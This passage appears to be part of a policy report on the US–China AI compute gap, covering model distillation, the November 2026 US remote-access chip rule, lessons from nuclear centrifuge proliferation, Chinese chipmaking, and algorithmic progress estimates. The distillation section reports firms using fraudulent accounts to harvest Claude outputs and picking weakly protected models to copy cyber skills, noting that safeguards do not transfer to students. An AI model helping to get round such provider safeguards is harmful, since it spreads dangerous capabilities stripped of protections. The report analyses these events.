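A company short of chips can also get some of the benefit of another company's chips by copying its models. In distillation, a developer sends many questions and tasks to a strong model, the teacher, and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce the same answers. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

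Distillation saves computing power because the teacher model's owner has already done the search for solutions. A model that learns to reason by trial and error has to attempt a problem many times, and much of the computing power goes on attempts that fail. A student model can start from finished solutions, and it needs surprisingly few of them. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model. It thinks the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

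A student model's size limits how much it can learn from its teacher. R1 was the teacher for several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch compares their scores on AIME and MATH, which test competition mathematics, and on GPQA, which tests difficult science questions. A model's active parameters are the ones it uses for each token it produces.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
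| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student still does well on MATH but loses most of the teacher's ability on AIME, and its GPQA score isn't far above the 25 per cent expected from random guessing. The largest student keeps most of the teacher's ability but uses nearly as many parameters per token as R1. The table is therefore better evidence of what small students lose than of how much compute a large one saves.

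The evidence on how much compute distillation saves is patchy. Epoch finds that distilled models needed several times less initial training compute than other models with the same scores on GPQA, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH. Results on a single test can overstate a distilled model's ability if its developer tuned it for that test. Across a broader set of tests, the open model Olmo 3 beat its peers with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training method, so Epoch treats that reduction as an upper bound on the saving from distillation.

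Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it. A student model also needs its own trial-and-error training to reason well across many kinds of task, which still takes chips. A developer can't overtake its rivals by copying them, but catching up this way leaves it more resources to develop its own ideas.

Figures from the Institute for Progress support this. It estimates that the United States has about sixteen times as much training compute as China, and that the best Chinese models lag by about six and a half months. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a sixteenfold gap between developers with equally good methods would mean a lag of about 14 months, while a lag of six and a half months corresponds to a gap of only 3.5 times. Chinese developers are therefore doing as well as if they had four or five times as much compute.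 The institute names distillation as a key factor, but it can't be the only one, since published research and departing employees also spread ideas. The calculation also compares whole countries, whose chips are spread unevenly among companies, so the gap between the leading developers may be different.

### Nearly 200 million exchanges

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed about 190 million exchanges to five companies: over 151 million to Alibaba, 23 million to Moonshot, 12.1 million to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Zhipu and 400,000 to the phone maker Xiaomi.

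The totals are a poor way to rank the companies because they cover different periods. Anthropic counted Alibaba's and Moonshot's exchanges from May to July but DeepSeek's over only 14 days, and DeepSeek averaged more than three times as many exchanges per day as Moonshot. The totals also include exchanges that weren't training material, since Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected.

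Moonshot denies that distillation explains its success, and in July it told China's National Business Daily that the gains in Kimi K3 came from original changes to the model's architecture. That may well be true of some of the gains, but a developer can improve its architecture and also copy a rival's answers. Anthropic can see the traffic to its own service, so its counts of exchanges deserve some weight, but it can't see what Moonshot trained on, and it competes with Moonshot for customers. The counts also don't measure how much the exchanges improved Kimi K3.

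A company can make its model harder to copy by blocking suspect accounts, showing users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text, or not releasing the model at all. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which aren't open to the general public. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu wanted to copy cyber skills from other companies' models. It gave up on Anthropic's Fable model, which had stronger safeguards, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model. One company's protections achieve less when another company leaves a strong model poorly protected.

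Distillation also affects danger more directly than extra chips do. Anthropic says that a student model can pick up dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the answers it learned from contained little about those subjects, while the teacher's safeguards don't carry over. The company cites its own research but gives no figures, and it wants governments to act against its competitors. Still, the claim is plausible, because general reasoning helps with dangerous tasks as well as harmless ones, and the student's developer has to decide whether to teach it to refuse. A chip shortage that pushes developers towards copying may therefore produce slightly weaker models with much weaker safeguards.

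### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States extended its controls from the sale of chips to their use. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any foreign data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the licence. Officials decide case by case. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, because BIS doesn't consider them a comparable threat.

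The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed, which is about 750 H100s. Linked data centres count together, according to The National Law Review. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a realistic rate for a large training run, 750 of them would need about five months for the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that Epoch estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking of 2025. A run 16 times as large, Epoch's guess for OpenAI's GPT-5, would take them nearly seven years. The rule therefore leaves enough computing power for a good deal of research and for running finished models on a modest scale, but not for training the next leading model.

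Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027 according to VOA, the American public broadcaster. To address smuggling as well as renting, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. American companies that report their shipments are exempt from this second requirement.

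ChinaTalk points out that the rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, and doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it. The rule's legal basis may also be weak. According to WilmerHale, BIS had earlier backed a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation to have that power.

### What has happened since

The first reports suggest delays. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but The Business Times reported late that month that it hadn't appeared. One person familiar with the matter said that better safeguards against distillation had partly held it up, and that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if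 it loses all its overseas computing. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. K4 would normally be due around January 2027, but a person with knowledge of the company's operations now expects it around the middle of that year.

These accounts come from a single Reuters investigation based on unnamed sources, and VOA's version of the delays cites Reuters. Some of the figures are predictions of what would happen if Moonshot lost all its overseas capacity, which hasn't happened yet. Two larger companies have spoken on the record. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years, as Hindustan Times reports.

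The rule is unlikely to explain why GLM-5.5 missed its November date, because the rule took effect only on the 19th and gave existing data centres another 90 days. Protection against distillation is a more likely reason, along with the ordinary delays of a very large project. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, which Zhipu released in the meantime.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that anti-distillation measures affect developers sooner than limits on remote computing do. Developers use copied answers to refine models between major releases, while the limits mainly affect the huge initial training runs behind flagship models. If Chan is right, the effect of the remote computing rule should appear in 2027, in models like Kimi K4.

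ChinaTalk estimates that the rule could extend America's lead in compute by six months, but the delay in capability could be much shorter. China rents a third of its best computing capacity. If it lost that third and effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, its developers would fall back by about two months on average. Moonshot could fall back much further because it depends heavily on foreign data centres.

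Developers are already looking for replacements. Moonshot has dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information, and is seeking capacity in Europe. It also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. It has reportedly begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to copy. A consultant quoted by Hindustan Times thinks middlemen may find capacity in Japan or Kazakhstan. Many Nvidia H200 chips are also reportedly in Hong Kong, and Beijing could let them into the mainland.

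The effect of chip restrictions on Chinese AI labs will depend on the labs' money as well as their chips. Alibaba, Tencent and the TikTok owner ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and they have income from other businesses. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu are unprofitable and have to keep releasing new models to attract investors, so a six-month delay could leave them short of money too. Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, called the combination of chip restrictions and anti-distillation measures a "total lockdown" in the short term, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

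Companies that build applications on existing models have hardly noticed the shortage. In an AFP article published in The Straits Times, Jia Zijian, founder of the education company Inspired AI, said that very few of these companies train their own models, and that those that do don't need especially powerful chips.

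## Whether states denied a technology build it themselves

Renting, smuggling and copying all leave Chinese developers dependent on technology that others make. Building their own chips would end that dependence. It would take longer, but foreign governments would find it much harder to stop. The best record of countries building a technology they were denied comes from the nuclear field. Since 1960 the United States has tried to keep other countries from learning to enrich uranium with centrifuges, and many have learned anyway. Chips are much harder to make than centrifuges, but China's chipmakers have far more money than those countries' centrifuge teams had.

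### What a gas centrifuge does

A uranium bomb needs a high proportion of uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically almost identical, so enrichment plants separate them by weight, which differs by only about 1 per cent. Most power stations use uranium with less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons programmes aim for more than 90 per cent.

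The older method, gaseous diffusion, pushes a uranium gas through membranes with microscopic holes. The lighter molecules move slightly faster, so they hit the membrane more often and slightly more of them get through. A gas centrifuge is a tube that spins the same gas at very high speed. The heavier molecules crowd against the wall, leaving the gas nearer the middle richer in uranium-235, the lighter isotope, and pipes draw off the two streams separately. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) reports that one diffusion stage changes the ratio of the two isotopes by at most 0.4 per cent, whereas a centrifuge typically changes it by 20 to 50 per cent. A diffusion plant therefore needs many more stages, each with a huge compressor.

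In a 2025 lecture, R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared diffusion and centrifuge plants. The American wartime diffusion plant K-25 covered 44 acres, employed 12,000 people and used three times as much electricity as Detroit. A centrifuge plant with the same output would fit into a high-school gymnasium, use about as much electricity as an office building and be much easier to hide. Wood and colleagues estimate that a centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, roughly what a food services building uses, while a diffusion plant uses 10,000.

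### Fourteen countries that managed alone

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) examines the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. Kemp studied what the machines require, used formerly secret American and British government assessments, and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran (MIT News, *3 Questions*).

Kemp reports in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014) that seventeen of the twenty countries with centrifuge programmes began with simple machines that export controls don't effectively cover. Fourteen developed, without foreign help, centrifuges suitable for making weapons. (Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts thirteen.) Among the programmes with known dates, development took an average of 25 months, give or take 11.

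The American and British programmes of the early 1960s never had more than 15 technical staff, and each produced a design ready for mass production in about 15 months. Australia's took almost six years, the longest on record, but never employed more than six people.

These figures cover only the development of a working centrifuge. A country must still build a plant full of them and then a bomb. All twenty countries acquired centrifuges, so 14 out of 20 isn't the chance of success for a country that tries. But the small teams and short development times show that many countries could manage the engineering.

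Controls on supply did little to stop simple centrifuges, partly because the United States had already published most of the basic information before it tried to make the subject secret. The materials and tools also had many ordinary uses. Governments can forbid the sale of ordinary goods to a weapons programme only if they know the programme exists, and they often didn't. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it 34 years later.

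The controls also became less effective over time. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes Kemp as saying that "the technologies needed to make nuclear weapons have remained static" while countries' industrial abilities have grown. Kemp concludes that institutions focused on technology are no longer enough, and that governments should address why countries want weapons. Kemp would still keep some controls because they slow the spread of high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb.

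### Where denial seems to have worked

Some specialists doubt that determined countries can do without foreign suppliers. According to *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges themselves and turned to illicit or questionable purchases abroad. Kemp answers that Pakistan and Iran had their own programmes before they got outside help, and that these would almost certainly have succeeded without it. Nobody can test the second claim, because both countries got help.

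Outside help was often poor. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge designs from a European company in the 1970s and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that these sales slowed the buyers, because the plans were incomplete, the design was needlessly difficult, and the buyers lacked the practical knowledge that engineers gain by doing the work. Pakistan spent six years on its version of the stolen design, while simpler home-grown machines took about two years on average.

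Khan's customers also used the same parts, which helped intelligence agencies recognise them. American and British agencies infiltrated the network and tracked parts from the factory to a ship they intercepted in 2003. Montgomery therefore calls the spread of centrifuges a net success for nonproliferation.

Countries that could not buy openly went to a black market that sold them bad designs and exposed them to surveillance. This counts in favour of controls, but Kemp warns that if governments shut down the black market, the next country may work alone from the start, and its programme could be both faster and harder to find.

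Even Libya, which looks like the strongest case for denial, probably didn't fail only because it was denied the technology. It tried for years and never came close to a bomb, but it had a supplier, Khan, and its programme stayed hidden for about 16 years. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who reconstructed the programme's history from archives and interviews, puts much of the blame on the Libyan state. CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons* explains that Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled the country's institutions to concentrate power, which made a complicated project very hard to run. According to VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, Braut-Hegghammer also argues that neither Gaddafi nor Iraq's Saddam Hussein made the bomb a top priority.

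Kemp also treats Libya as an exception, held back by its own institutions, and tells MIT News that technology barriers can make such institutional weaknesses worse. At most, that seems to be what denial achieved in Libya. Gaddafi gave up the programme in return for sanctions relief and better relations with the West.

Iraq got further, building and testing a centrifuge with the help of German engineers just before the war of January 1991. The Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics* describes Iraq as having "almost managed it". The war interrupted the programme at least as much as any shortage of parts did.

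In 1964 Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that a highly industrial country would need eight years to produce weapons material with centrifuges, or five if it knew something of American work. A country with limited industry would need nine years, or seven with that knowledge. The least industrial countries could not do it alone, but might do it in nine years with foreign advisers and equipment, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012). On these estimates, secrecy delayed countries that could do the work themselves by two or three years and stopped only the least industrial ones.

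*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) offers a broader defence of controls. Countries that want a bomb usually buy some of the technology, and they get better terms when many suppliers compete. Great powers can restrict this trade if they cooperate. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when the superpowers' rivalry made cooperation hard. Two did so from 1975 to 1990, and one from 1991 to 2014.

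The decline fits this theory, but it also fits Kemp's view that most countries don't want the bomb enough to build one. Most countries that could make weapons material, such as Sweden and Italy, never built a weapon. Kemp thinks good relations with the United States and a widespread rejection of nuclear weapons explain much of their restraint. The failure of supply controls therefore gave more countries the ability to build bombs, but far fewer built them.

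### China's own chips

China already makes AI processors in large numbers. Huawei designs the best-known line, Ascend, and relies on the state-backed company SMIC to manufacture it. SMIC's nearest foreign equivalent is TSMC of Taiwan, which makes Nvidia's chips.

According to an essay published by the Asia Society, SMIC's most advanced process costs an estimated 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's equivalent, and its yield, the share of chips that work, is reportedly about a third of TSMC's. If the extra cost is per silicon wafer, which is cut into many chips, each working chip costs SMIC 4.2 to 4.5 times as much as it costs TSMC. The true ratio could be quite different, because the essay defends the export controls and the yield figure is unconfirmed.

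SMIC also can't make enough of them. Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and that figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. It could fall that far even if Huawei's output held steady, if Nvidia's quadrupled over those two years.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives some idea of what Ascend chips can do in large numbers. Epoch AI estimates that it has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If both sites worked equally efficiently, a training run that took one month using all of Colossus 2 would take about 14 months at Horinger.

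Chinese chipmakers are gaining share in their home market. The Hindustan Times reports that Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about twice its share two years earlier, and that the bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90 per cent of that market in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. But American controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Beijing has in effect blocked the H200. Chinese companies could therefore win 90 per cent of sales and still leave their customers with far less computing power than they want.

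### Why lithography and memory are so hard

To make a processor, a lithography machine shines patterns of light onto a coated silicon wafer, and other machines etch those patterns into it. The factory repeats this layer by layer until it has built billions of tiny switches. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), while the previous generation used 193. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these advanced machines, and the Netherlands has not let it sell any to China.

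SMIC therefore uses the older machines and has to print its finest layers in several passes. Each pass must line up with the last to within a few nanometres. Every extra pass takes machine time and adds another chance of ruining the chip, which helps explain the higher cost and lower yield. SMIC is also slow to expand, largely because it has trouble getting high-end chipmaking tools, according to the Hindustan Times.

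A fast processor also needs fast memory, or it spends much of its time waiting for data. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of several stacked memory chips joined by thousands of tiny vertical connections. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron dominate production. China's main hope for making its own HBM is CXMT. The company has begun making HBM3, a generation the South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

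Stacking makes good yields hard to reach because one bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If each layer works with probability p, and the failures are independent, a stack of n layers works with probability:

stack yield = p^n

If each of eight layers has a 99 per cent chance of success, 92 per cent of stacks work. At 82 per cent per layer, only about 20 per cent do. A manufacturer could therefore get most layers right and still throw away most of its stacks. The calculation also suggests that CXMT's yields could rise quickly once it fixes its worst faults. It doesn't give CXMT's actual failure rate, because real factories test chips before stacking them and have other problems too.

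Good processors are of little use without enough memory, so money spent on SMIC alone won't solve China's problem. The Asia Society essay also reports a shortage of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Basic centrifuges are much simpler than AI chips. Kemp says designing one takes about as much work as three or four doctoral dissertations. By contrast, ASML and its suppliers took about two decades to bring to market the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make advanced chips. But even centrifuges become difficult when a country wants an enrichment industry instead of a few bombs. Japan built a large enrichment plant, and almost all of its centrifuges eventually broke. Kemp says that Japanese and Brazilian engineers never learned how to make their centrifuges last.

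A weapons programme can succeed despite a lot of waste because its goal doesn't change. A simple bomb needs no more enriched uranium now than it did in 1960, so old, inefficient centrifuges can still produce enough. A Chinese chipmaker trying to match Nvidia, however, has to catch up with a company that keeps releasing better chips. By the time CXMT started making HBM3, South Korean firms had moved on to newer generations.

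For AI safety, though, the target may also be fixed, because a developer can reach a particular dangerous capability late and with worse chips than Nvidia's.

Chips are easier to control than centrifuges because they depend on fewer suppliers. A government that wants to slow another country's chip industry can concentrate on ASML, the three big memory makers and a few other firms, most of them in the United States or allied countries. By Gheorghe's reasoning, these conditions favor denial as long as the governments concerned keep cooperating. China remains vulnerable even where it makes its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply.

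Chip production is also hard to hide, because chip factories are large and their owners have to buy specialised machines and find customers. AI data centres are hard to hide too. A leading one needs hundreds of megawatts or more, while a small centrifuge plant needs about four, by Union Carbide's 1960 estimate. The US government can name SMIC and Huawei in its rules, but it was unaware of some centrifuge programmes for decades. Controls are easier to enforce when production is visible, but they don't shut down a factory that already has its machines.

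The biggest difference between this case and Libya's is China itself. Weak institutions crippled Libya's nuclear programme, but they are no obstacle to China's government, which has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on semiconductors since 2014. Chips are much harder to build than centrifuges, but hardly any country is better placed to try.

### When denial speeds up production at home

Critics argue that the American controls have backfired by pushing Beijing to invest in chips and Chinese companies to buy from Huawei. But according to the Asia Society essay, China's drive for self-sufficiency began in 2014, well before the main chip controls, and the controls forced Chinese firms to use worse products at a critical time.

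The dates show that the controls didn't create Beijing's ambition. But a chipmaker needs customers as well as subsidies, and the controls helped Huawei find them. Chinese AI companies had good reasons to prefer Nvidia, whose chips were better and whose software they already knew. When Washington restricted those chips, Huawei gained buyers it might not have won on merit, and they brought revenue and feedback on what didn't work. Beijing's own limits on Nvidia's H200 also steer buyers to Huawei, so American policy doesn't account for all of Huawei's growth.

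Washington's restrictions on finished chips protect Chinese manufacturers from foreign competition, much as a high tariff would, but its restrictions on the machines for making chips make it harder for them to use that protection. This is probably why demand for domestic chips in China is now strong, but its factories produce too few of them and at a high price. If Washington blocked Nvidia's chips but let SMIC buy any machine it wanted, China's chip industry would probably grow much faster.

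Denying a country a technology is most likely to speed up domestic production when the country can get the tools elsewhere and has people who know how to use them. By the 1970s, many countries met both conditions for simple centrifuges. When a vital tool comes from only one or two suppliers, denial mostly makes domestic products worse and more expensive, at least until the country can build the tool itself. The denying states' advantage can last for years, but it shrinks if the tool stops improving or a new supplier appears.

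After two Israeli air strikes on reactors, the outcome depended largely on whether the country could replace what it had lost. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007 that North Korea had apparently supplied, and the programme ended because Syria could not rebuild it alone. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began developing its own centrifuges, which foreign intelligence agencies failed to detect. Bombing is, however, a far more drastic step than refusing a licence.

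When a country makes its own chips, the foreign supplier also loses the influence it keeps when it rents chips out. Alibaba expects to train its Qwen models increasingly on chips designed by its subsidiary T-Head, according to the Hindustan Times.

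## Whether better algorithms cancel a limit on computing power

Building a chip industry to relieve a shortage of chips takes years and a great deal of money. Better training methods can also relieve the shortage, and they spread far more easily because anyone can use a published method without a licence. A limit measured in chips or operations therefore weakens over time, even if everybody obeys it.

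How quickly better algorithms weaken a limit on computing power is highly uncertain. Algorithmic gains of 3 times a year would make up for a tenfold shortage of compute in about two years, and gains of 60 times a year would do so in about seven months. On the most pessimistic reading of another set of results, making up the shortage would take about 27 years.

### How researchers measure better methods

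Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from how capable models have become and how much compute was used to train them. They estimate how much of the improvement the extra compute explains and attribute the rest to better methods. Because the remainder also includes gains from better training data, "algorithmic progress" is a loose term for it.

The standard estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Epoch AI researchers who compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to three. The 95 per cent range for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.8 and 6.3 times.

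*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other estimates close to this one, about fourfold a year from Amodei and about threefold a year from an analysis of open-model prices. They support the standard figure less than they seem to, because Amodei was guessing and the prices reflect the cost of running a finished model, which can fall without training getting cheaper.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and the scoring method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that:

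capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much models gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared larger and smaller models from the same family, which share methods and data and differ mainly in compute. They then measured how much b rose each year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of:

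e^(yearly rise in b ÷ k)

With a yearly rise of 0.297 and a k of 0.168, the yearly factor is about 6. But only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data to estimate k, and they gave different values. Because k is in the exponent, small differences in k change the factor a lot. The factor is four or five for two of the families and 20 for the third. With statistical error included, it ranges from 1 to 50.

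The highest figure, 16 to 60 times a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The paper fits a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that used compute most efficiently. It also counts post-training (refining a model after its initial training), which the standard estimate leaves out.

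This measures how fast the compute needed to reach a level that somebody has already reached falls. That is the right measure for a developer short of chips, but it is easy to inflate. Later developers may tune their models to existing tests, or distil a stronger model and so benefit from compute that someone else used. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better data. If so, a developer with money but few chips could get part of the gain by buying data, as many already do.

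### What it costs to find a better method

Researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, made the first attempt to measure how much computing power those experiments take. Barnett listed 36 improvements to initial training that were used in two openly documented models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total operations in the published experiments and the speed of the hardware.

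Many of the 36 improvements took very little computing power to develop. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine, whose eight chips together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Nine of the improvements needed hardly any computation. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could check that the result was still right without training a whole model.

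A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the algorithmic improvements, and so would a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

The main weakness of the study is that papers describe successes. Barnett's totals leave out the compute used on the many ideas that fail, which could be a lot. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent.

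Counting failed attempts weakens Barnett's result, but the compute they used would have to be enormous to overturn it. Barnett's list allows a rough estimate of the effect. Half of the 36 improvements used 10^21 FLOP or less, so a cap at that level would have allowed 18 of them. If failed attempts raised the compute needed for each improvement tenfold, the cap would have allowed 14. If they raised it a hundredfold, the cap would have allowed 11, including the nine that needed hardly any operations.

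A bigger problem is that the eight improvements from 2024 all used at least 10^21 FLOP. Seven of them used more than 6 × 10^22, which would keep eight H100s busy for at least seven months at a realistic speed. So the half that a strict cap would have allowed is all older work, and a developer under that cap today might find much less.

Among algorithmic improvements that needed a significant number of operations, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the amount of hardware needed roughly doubled. If the trend continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks that caps at that level might slow progress. The American rule of November 2026 lets a foreign data centre devote about 750 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence, so it may leave less room for research each year.

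However, researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. Barnett points out that the study overstates the effect of a cap because it leaves this out. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 improvements that Barnett found in DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI adds that a developer short of compute has more reason to gamble on an unusual idea, while a company planning a huge training run may stick to methods it trusts.

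Most of the biggest algorithmic advances, including the Transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Both companies can afford to test ideas at scale, and OpenAI pays junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Scarcity alone seems unlikely to make a poorer developer more inventive than them for long.

A poorer developer can copy a rival's methods instead. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite having limited information. But even a developer that learned all of a rival's methods on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, as Epoch AI notes, and the rival would keep advancing during that time.

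### Gains that need large training runs

Barnett counts improvements without measuring how much compute each one saves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by researchers mostly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measures these savings. The researchers put older components back into a small modern Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested changes since the LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given a factor of 21.7.

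The researchers then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. They extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, and broke down the total saving since 2012:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
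| Switching from LSTMs to Transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| All of them together | about 3,360 |

An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930. The revision roughly halved that total but left the 2.6 unchanged, so the part that doesn't depend on scale looks fairly stable. The 352 is much less certain because it relies on a very long extrapolation from experiments whose largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest models today.

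Together with Barnett's figures, this implies that the Transformer took little compute to discover but saves the most compute for those who train large models. A tight limit could therefore leave a developer free to do research but unable to train models large enough to get most of the benefit.

Some of the progress that researchers have credited to better methods really came from growth in compute. Suppose a company trains a larger Transformer every year, using the same improved version of the design each time. Its methods seem to get about 63 per cent better each year when compared with LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with size. But their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold every year. A developer whose compute stopped growing would no longer get the part of the apparent progress that comes from scale.

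Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes a related problem in image recognition. If researchers choose a hard target, better methods seem to explain almost all the progress, because early models might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach it. If they choose an easy target, methods look unimportant, because early models can reach it with extra compute alone.

A later paper, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, held data and model size fixed and found a gain of about 1.6 times a year. That is closer to what a developer with a fixed amount of compute could expect, although it leaves out any benefit from gathering more data or changing the model's size.

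### How long a tenfold gap lasts

Suppose a developer has a tenth of the leader's compute, and the leader stands still. If methods improve by a factor of r each year, the follower reaches the leader's level after:

years = ln 10 ÷ ln r

| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | Time to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | MIRI, upper figure | 7 months |
| 16 | MIRI, lower figure | 10 months |
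| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 15 months |
| 3 | Standard estimate for 2012–2023 | 2.1 years |
| 2.1 | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, all gains | 3.1 years |
| 1.6 | Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 4.9 years |
| 1.09 | Gains that help equally at every scale | 27 years |

The last row spreads the 2.6-fold gain over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023. It is far too pessimistic for a company like Moonshot, because it assumes the follower gets nothing from improvements that need scale. A tenth of the leader's compute is still a huge amount. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with about 300 times the compute at which the Transformer's advantage reaches 352-fold.

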